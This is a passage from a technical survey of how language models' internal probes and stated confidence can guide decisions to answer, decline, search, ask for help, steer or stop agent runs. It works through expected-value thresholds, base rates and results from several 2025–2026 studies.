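These results suggest a shared signal rather than quirks of one dataset, but they are weak evidence that a model has privileged knowledge about itself. A probe that works unchanged on several models is probably detecting something they have in common, such as how difficult a problem is or how promising a solution looks. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether the signal generalises and whether it reflects privileged knowledge.

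### Checks for a general signal

The failures suggest several requirements for anyone who claims to have found a general correctness signal:

- Choose the probe, layer and threshold before looking at results from the new condition.
- Compare the fixed probe with one trained on the new condition, and with output probabilities, visible text, length and difficulty.
- Test transfer in both directions, and between tasks that need different skills.
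- Include questions the model gets right only some of the time, and compare right and wrong answers to the same question.
- Rephrase and negate the questions or statements, and regrade a sample of answers under different rules.
- Retest the probe after any fine-tuning, and check that its score follows knowledge the model loses as well as knowledge it gains.

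## Using the signal to decide whether to answer, search, ask or stop

A system that can estimate its chance of being right still has to decide whether to answer, decline, search for documents, pass the question to a person or a stronger model, or give up on a task it has started. The best choice depends on the estimate and on what each outcome is worth. For this purpose, a prediction based only on how hard the question looks is just as useful as a signal private to the model, if it is as accurate.

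### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer gains *b*, a wrong one loses *c*, and declining is worth nothing. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth on average

*p·b* − (1 − *p*)·*c*

This is above zero when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

With a benefit of *b* = 1 for a right answer and a penalty of *c* = 4 for a wrong one, the system should answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.8. If the penalty equals the benefit, the threshold drops to 0.5.

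*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes putting this rule in test instructions, which would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn none, and a mistake would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, or 4 points when *t* = 0.8. Without a stated threshold, no single model can suit every user, because a model that guesses often enough to do well in a quiz would guess too often for a pharmacist.

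The threshold rises when the system has a better alternative than declining. If the best alternative is worth *v*, the system should answer when *p* is above (*c* + *v*)/(*b* + *c*). Suppose a search counts as a loss of 0.2 and leads to a right answer 90% of the time. With the same gains and losses as before, searching is worth 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the system should answer from memory only when *p* is above 0.86. At 0.83, it should search, even though answering from memory would be better than declining.

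The rule compares *p* with a fixed number, so the estimates have to be calibrated. A model that states 90% confidence on a group of questions but gets only 70% of them right would answer them all and lose half a point per question on average. Its AUROC would not reveal this overconfidence. Designers can correct for it by moving the threshold, but they need graded answers to similar questions, because both probes and stated confidence often behave differently on new kinds of task.

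Calibration isn't enough either. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but under this rule it would decline every question. If its accuracy is 95% on half the questions and 45% on the other half, a score that separated the two halves would let it answer the first half and gain an average of 0.75 points per answer.

### Rare errors and false alarms

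Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A detector flags 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It raises 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, so only 32% of its 140 flags are correct. If 500 of the answers were wrong, the same detector would raise 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, so 90% of its flags would be correct. Many probe experiments use equal numbers of successes and failures, which makes flags look more reliable than they would be where mistakes are rare.

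Whether 32% is good enough depends on the penalty for a mistake. Withholding all 140 flagged answers prevents 45 mistakes but also loses 95 right answers. If right answers earn 1 point each, withholding gains 85 points overall when the penalty is 4 points, but loses 50 when it is 1 point. The threshold rule gives the same result, because flagged answers are right 68% of the time, which is below the 80% threshold for a 4-point penalty but above the 50% threshold for a 1-point penalty.

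Base rates also affect how to read the results of *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception* (2025). Ni, Bi and colleagues trained small nonlinear classifiers on middle-layer hidden states of four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to predict whether each answer would be right. For Llama3-8B on Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries, the classifiers' predictions were correct 73.8% of the time before the model answered and up to 75.4% afterwards. But the model got only 27.5% of the questions right, so always predicting failure would have been correct 72.5% of the time. With plain prompts, most of the results on Natural Questions and HotpotQA were within three points of that baseline.

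Ni and colleagues conclude that models judge their limits better on harder questions, and that reasoning before answering can make this judgement worse. Both patterns may come from the base rate, which is how often the model answers correctly. When Llama3-8B reasoned first, a classifier that predicted before each answer whether it would be correct was right less often, at 65.2%. But the model's own accuracy rose to 44%, so the baseline of always predicting a wrong answer fell to 55.7%. The classifier's lead over this baseline therefore grew from about 1 point to about 10.

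The classifiers gave some information about whether the model would succeed, even with plain prompts. The published figures imply that Llama3-8B was right on 54% of the search queries where the classifier predicted success and on 22% of the rest. A system that had to be right 80% of the time could not rely on the model in either group, although a graded score might identify a smaller group where it could.

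To catch more mistakes, Ni and colleagues had the model list ten possible answers to each question, then used these to make multiple-choice versions with two, four, six and eight options. If the classifier predicted success on the original question but on none of the four new versions, they changed the prediction to failure. This raised the share of wrong answers detected by 5.6 percentage points on Natural Questions and 4.9 on HotpotQA. For Llama3-8B on the search queries, somewhat more than half of the newly rejected answers were wrong, so the change clearly helps if giving a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a correct one, but makes little difference if the two are equally bad.

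### Models acting on their own estimates

Barkan and colleagues tested how models use estimates of their own chances of success by offering them programming contracts. A working program earned $1 and a faulty one cost $1, so to maximise expected profit, a model should have accepted any contract it had more than a 50% chance of completing. Each run had nine contracts, and the model could see its earlier decisions and results. Across 512 runs, half the tasks were solvable, so accepting everything or declining everything would have earned nothing on average. Perfect choices would have earned $0.50 per contract offered.

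The models' choices were consistent with the probabilities they stated. For each model at each level of accumulated profit, a single probability cut-off accounted for nearly all its decisions. The models were also somewhat risk-averse. But their estimates led to poor results, because every model still expected to succeed on more than half the tasks, even after repeated failures.

Some models nevertheless learned to earn more. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of those it was offered, and its profits rose, although its AUROC didn't improve and its stated chances of success fell only a little. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved mainly by accepting fewer contracts. GPT-4.1 kept accepting about as many as before and earned almost nothing.

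This works because a model that accepts every task gets no benefit from ranking them. Suppose a model can solve 65% of the tasks in the half it rates highest. Accepting only that half earns $0.15 per contract offered, while accepting all of them earns nothing.

For most of the models, Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that the models in the original group had either all solved or all failed. A model could therefore make a profit on the contracts just by recognising tasks that are hard for all of them. The prompt also told the models to decline when unsure and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, so they might learn less without that advice.

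The penalty in that experiment was always $1. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models one point for a right answer and none for declining, and varied the penalty for a wrong answer up to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The ten models tested, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, still answered almost every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

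The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues also found that choices mostly fitted the models' stated confidence when the penalty was 5 points or less. A model that states 85% confidence should answer when the threshold is 50%, but not when it is 99%. The models seem to answer in a way that suits low penalties, and they don't adjust when the penalty rises. Consistency between ratings and choices is also weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, because Kumaran found that ratings can predict a model's later decision better than they predict whether it is right.

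### Reasoning longer or searching

A reasoning model can respond to a difficult question by reasoning for longer. Aijaz and colleagues found that two of the three reasoning models they examined did this when asked about facts they didn't know. On Arabic questions, Gemma-4-12B used an average of 1,062 reasoning tokens for unknown facts and 561 for known ones. The averages for gpt-oss-120B were 412 and 210, while Qwen3.6-35B used about the same number for both.

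At least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens spent on unknown facts came before a wrong answer, partly because unknown facts are by definition the ones the model mostly gets wrong. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has stored, though it can't supply one the model never learned. A fairer measure of that help is how many more facts the model gets right when it reasons more. Switching reasoning on raised the known share of Arabic facts from 6.5% to 9.0% for Gemma-4-12B. Going from low to high effort on gpt-oss-120B used about 20 times as many tokens and raised the known share from 11.5% to 16.1%. Most of that gain appeared by medium effort, and in English the highest setting did slightly worse than medium.

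Aijaz and colleagues then used their existing samples to simulate a router, which decides what to do with each question. The router tests one answer from the model and lets the model answer again only if the first answer is right. The table covers Gemma-4-12B on about 734,000 Arabic questions.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 8.5% | 90.3% | 1.1% |
| Reason, then answer | 11.9% | 87.8% | 0.3% |
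| Test, then answer or decline | 6.9% | 1.6% | 91.5% |
| Test, then answer or search | 87.3% | 1.6% | 11.1% |

Compared with answering directly, declining after a failed test lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and reduced wrong answers by a factor of 56. But the router checks the first answer against the answer key, so it only works on questions whose answers are already known. The result shows how much an almost perfect signal would help. A real probe would let through many more wrong answers.

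Even the ideal router gains little from answering when mistakes are heavily penalized. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four, the router scores about half a point per 100 questions, compared with zero for declining them all and a loss of about 350 points for answering directly. Nearly all of its advantage over answering directly comes from declining, because the model knows so few of these facts.

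The search result is also a best case. It assumes that the search always returns the passage the fact came from, and that the model answers correctly whenever that passage contains enough information. The passage did so for 87.9% of the facts checked, so under the same assumptions, searching for every question would be right 87.9% of the time. The router therefore adds no accuracy here and avoids only about one search in twelve. It would avoid many more on questions that the model mostly gets right without searching.

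### Finding a mistake and correcting it

A correct flag helps only if the system then does something useful. Suppose a share *q* of the flagged answers are wrong, and the system's response corrects a share *r* of those but spoils a share *d* of the right ones. Accuracy on the flagged answers changes by

*q·r* − (1 − *q*)·*d*

which is positive when *q* is above *d*/(*r* + *d*). This has the same form as the threshold for answering, with the harm done to right answers in place of the cost of a mistake.

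Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, studied a student model that can ask a teacher model for help while solving a mathematics problem. The student pauses and writes several possible questions. A small nonlinear probe uses the student's hidden states before and after each question to predict how often the student would reach the right answer. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the student sends the question with the highest prediction and rewrites its current step using the teacher's reply. In a more selective version, a separate model that grades reasoning steps decides when to use the probe.

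The students were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and Olmo-3-7B-Think. The selective version intervened in 539 of 3,839 cases, and the student had originally got 51.4% of those wrong. But accuracy on those cases rose by only 0.22 percentage points. The published breakdown implies that the questions raised accuracy by about 7.4 points where the student had been wrong and lowered it by about as much where it had been right. The break-even value of *q* was therefore about 50%, which the probe and grader barely exceeded.

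The harm was greatest, a drop of 13.8 points, on problems the student had got right in all five attempts. Luo and colleagues suggest that asking a question implies that something is wrong, so the student changes its answer. The teacher was also the same model as the student in most experiments, so its replies rarely added information. Using Qwen3-14B to teach the 1.7-billion-parameter student helped slightly in the selective version, but when the system considered questions at fixed intervals, the stronger teacher gave worse results than the student teaching itself.

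The same rule applies to handing the whole problem to a stronger model. Here, *d* is the share of the weaker model's right answers that the stronger model gets wrong. This share is usually small, so the main disadvantage of a false alarm is the price of the extra call.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct a model's mistakes by changing its hidden states, a method called steering. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B short descriptions of 400 patients, 144 of whom faced a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the hazards. A linear probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The best steering corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses. At a tenth of that strength, there were 5 changes of each kind. Steering with 20 features from a sparse autoencoder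 changed no decisions, although those features were among 3,695 associated with hazards.

These counts cover only the hazards, so they don't show how many harmless cases the same steering would make the model flag as hazards. A change that made the model more likely to flag any case would also score well.

The gap between the probe and the model's answers is probably also smaller than it looks. The automatic grader searched for urgent phrases and missed many replies that told a third person to act, such as by contacting the patient's doctor. A better grader raised the share of hazards detected from 45% to 73%. The sources of the cases may have helped the probe too. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only where a case came from would reach an AUROC of 0.83.

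Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as an independent monitor that sends cases to a person for review. That avoids the problem of steering but brings back false alarms. Only 6% of the real messages contained a hazard, so a monitor that caught 90% of hazards and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless messages would raise nearly two false alarms for each hazard it found. This could still be worthwhile if a review takes a few minutes and a missed hazard could be fatal.

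### Stopping a run early

Ending a failing run saves the remaining work and doesn't require the system to correct anything, but it risks stopping a run that would have succeeded. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a linear probe after each of the first six rounds of an agent's work and ended the run if the predicted chance of failure exceeded that round's threshold. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop and on TextCraft, a text-based crafting game.

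With thresholds meant to preserve 90% of the successful runs, the system saved 25% to 60% of the generated tokens, depending on the model and the task. At 60%, a fixed token budget would produce more than twice as many successes, given a steady supply of similar tasks. The probes were already useful in the first round, when features of the agent's visible behaviour, such as error messages and token probabilities, barely beat chance. Relying on an agent's stated confidence instead would be risky, since some agents grow more confident while they are failing.

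Repeated checks make it harder to control how many successful runs are lost. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs continue, together they preserve between 96% and 98%, depending on how many of the same runs they stop. Six such checks could preserve as few as 88%. Ruan and colleagues therefore chose the six thresholds together, by simulating complete runs on tasks that were not used in the final test.

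They also calculated how much evidence a guarantee requires. If a system preserves a share *ρ* of successful runs, the chance that all of *n* successful test runs survive is *ρⁿ*. For *ρ* = 0.98 and *n* = 149, this is about 5%. So 149 successful test runs, with none stopped, are just enough to establish with 95% confidence that the system preserves at least 98%. A guarantee of 99% needs 299 successful runs, however good the probe is. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would need about 6,000 runs to produce that many. The guarantee would apply only to the same model on the same kind of task.

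### An outside reader or a trained model

On SelfAware, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a clear internal signal of whether a question was answerable, but its refusals didn't follow that signal. A linear probe at layer 15 separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. The model declined only 24.4% of the 1,031 unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so its refusals followed answerability no better than chance. A weak signal doesn't explain this, because the signal that a question was unanswerable was stronger, on average, for the unanswerable questions the model answered than for those it declined.

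An outside reader could use the probe's output to block questions before the model answers. If the probe's error rate were the same for answerable and unanswerable questions, it would let through about 27 unanswerable questions and wrongly block about 61 of the 2,338 answerable ones. This looks much better than the model's own choices, but the probe solves a narrower problem. Its labels record only whether a question has an answer, so it would let through an answerable trivia question even if Llama didn't know the answer. Llama may not have known the answers to some of the 27% it declined, in which case it was right to decline them. The probe may also partly recognise how the two groups are written, because only the answerable questions came from existing trivia collections.

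An outside rule can also use the confidence a model states. Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of at least 10 points, this reduced the losses of all ten models. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's average score rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. But the rule did not correct the models' inflated confidence, and all ten scores were still below zero, so always declining would have been better.

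If a separate system reads the model's uncertainty, its operator can adjust the threshold when the stakes change and measure the system's errors without retraining the model. But a probe needs access to the hidden states, labelled examples from the intended use, and new tests after the model changes. A model trained to act on its own uncertainty needs none of this while it is running, and it can choose to search or ask a question partway through its work. However, its training may build in one attitude to risk. For instance, some chat models tend to decline unless they recognise a name, which is a response to familiarity rather than to how serious a mistake would be.

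*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) tries to remove that limitation by training models to follow a confidence target given in the prompt. Earlier methods rewarded right answers, penalised mistakes and allowed the model to decline, but they kept the penalty fixed. A previous attempt put the target in the prompt, but the model's behaviour did not change with the target. A model that had learned to follow the target would answer fewer questions as it rose, and the percentage of its answers that were right would be at least as high as the target.
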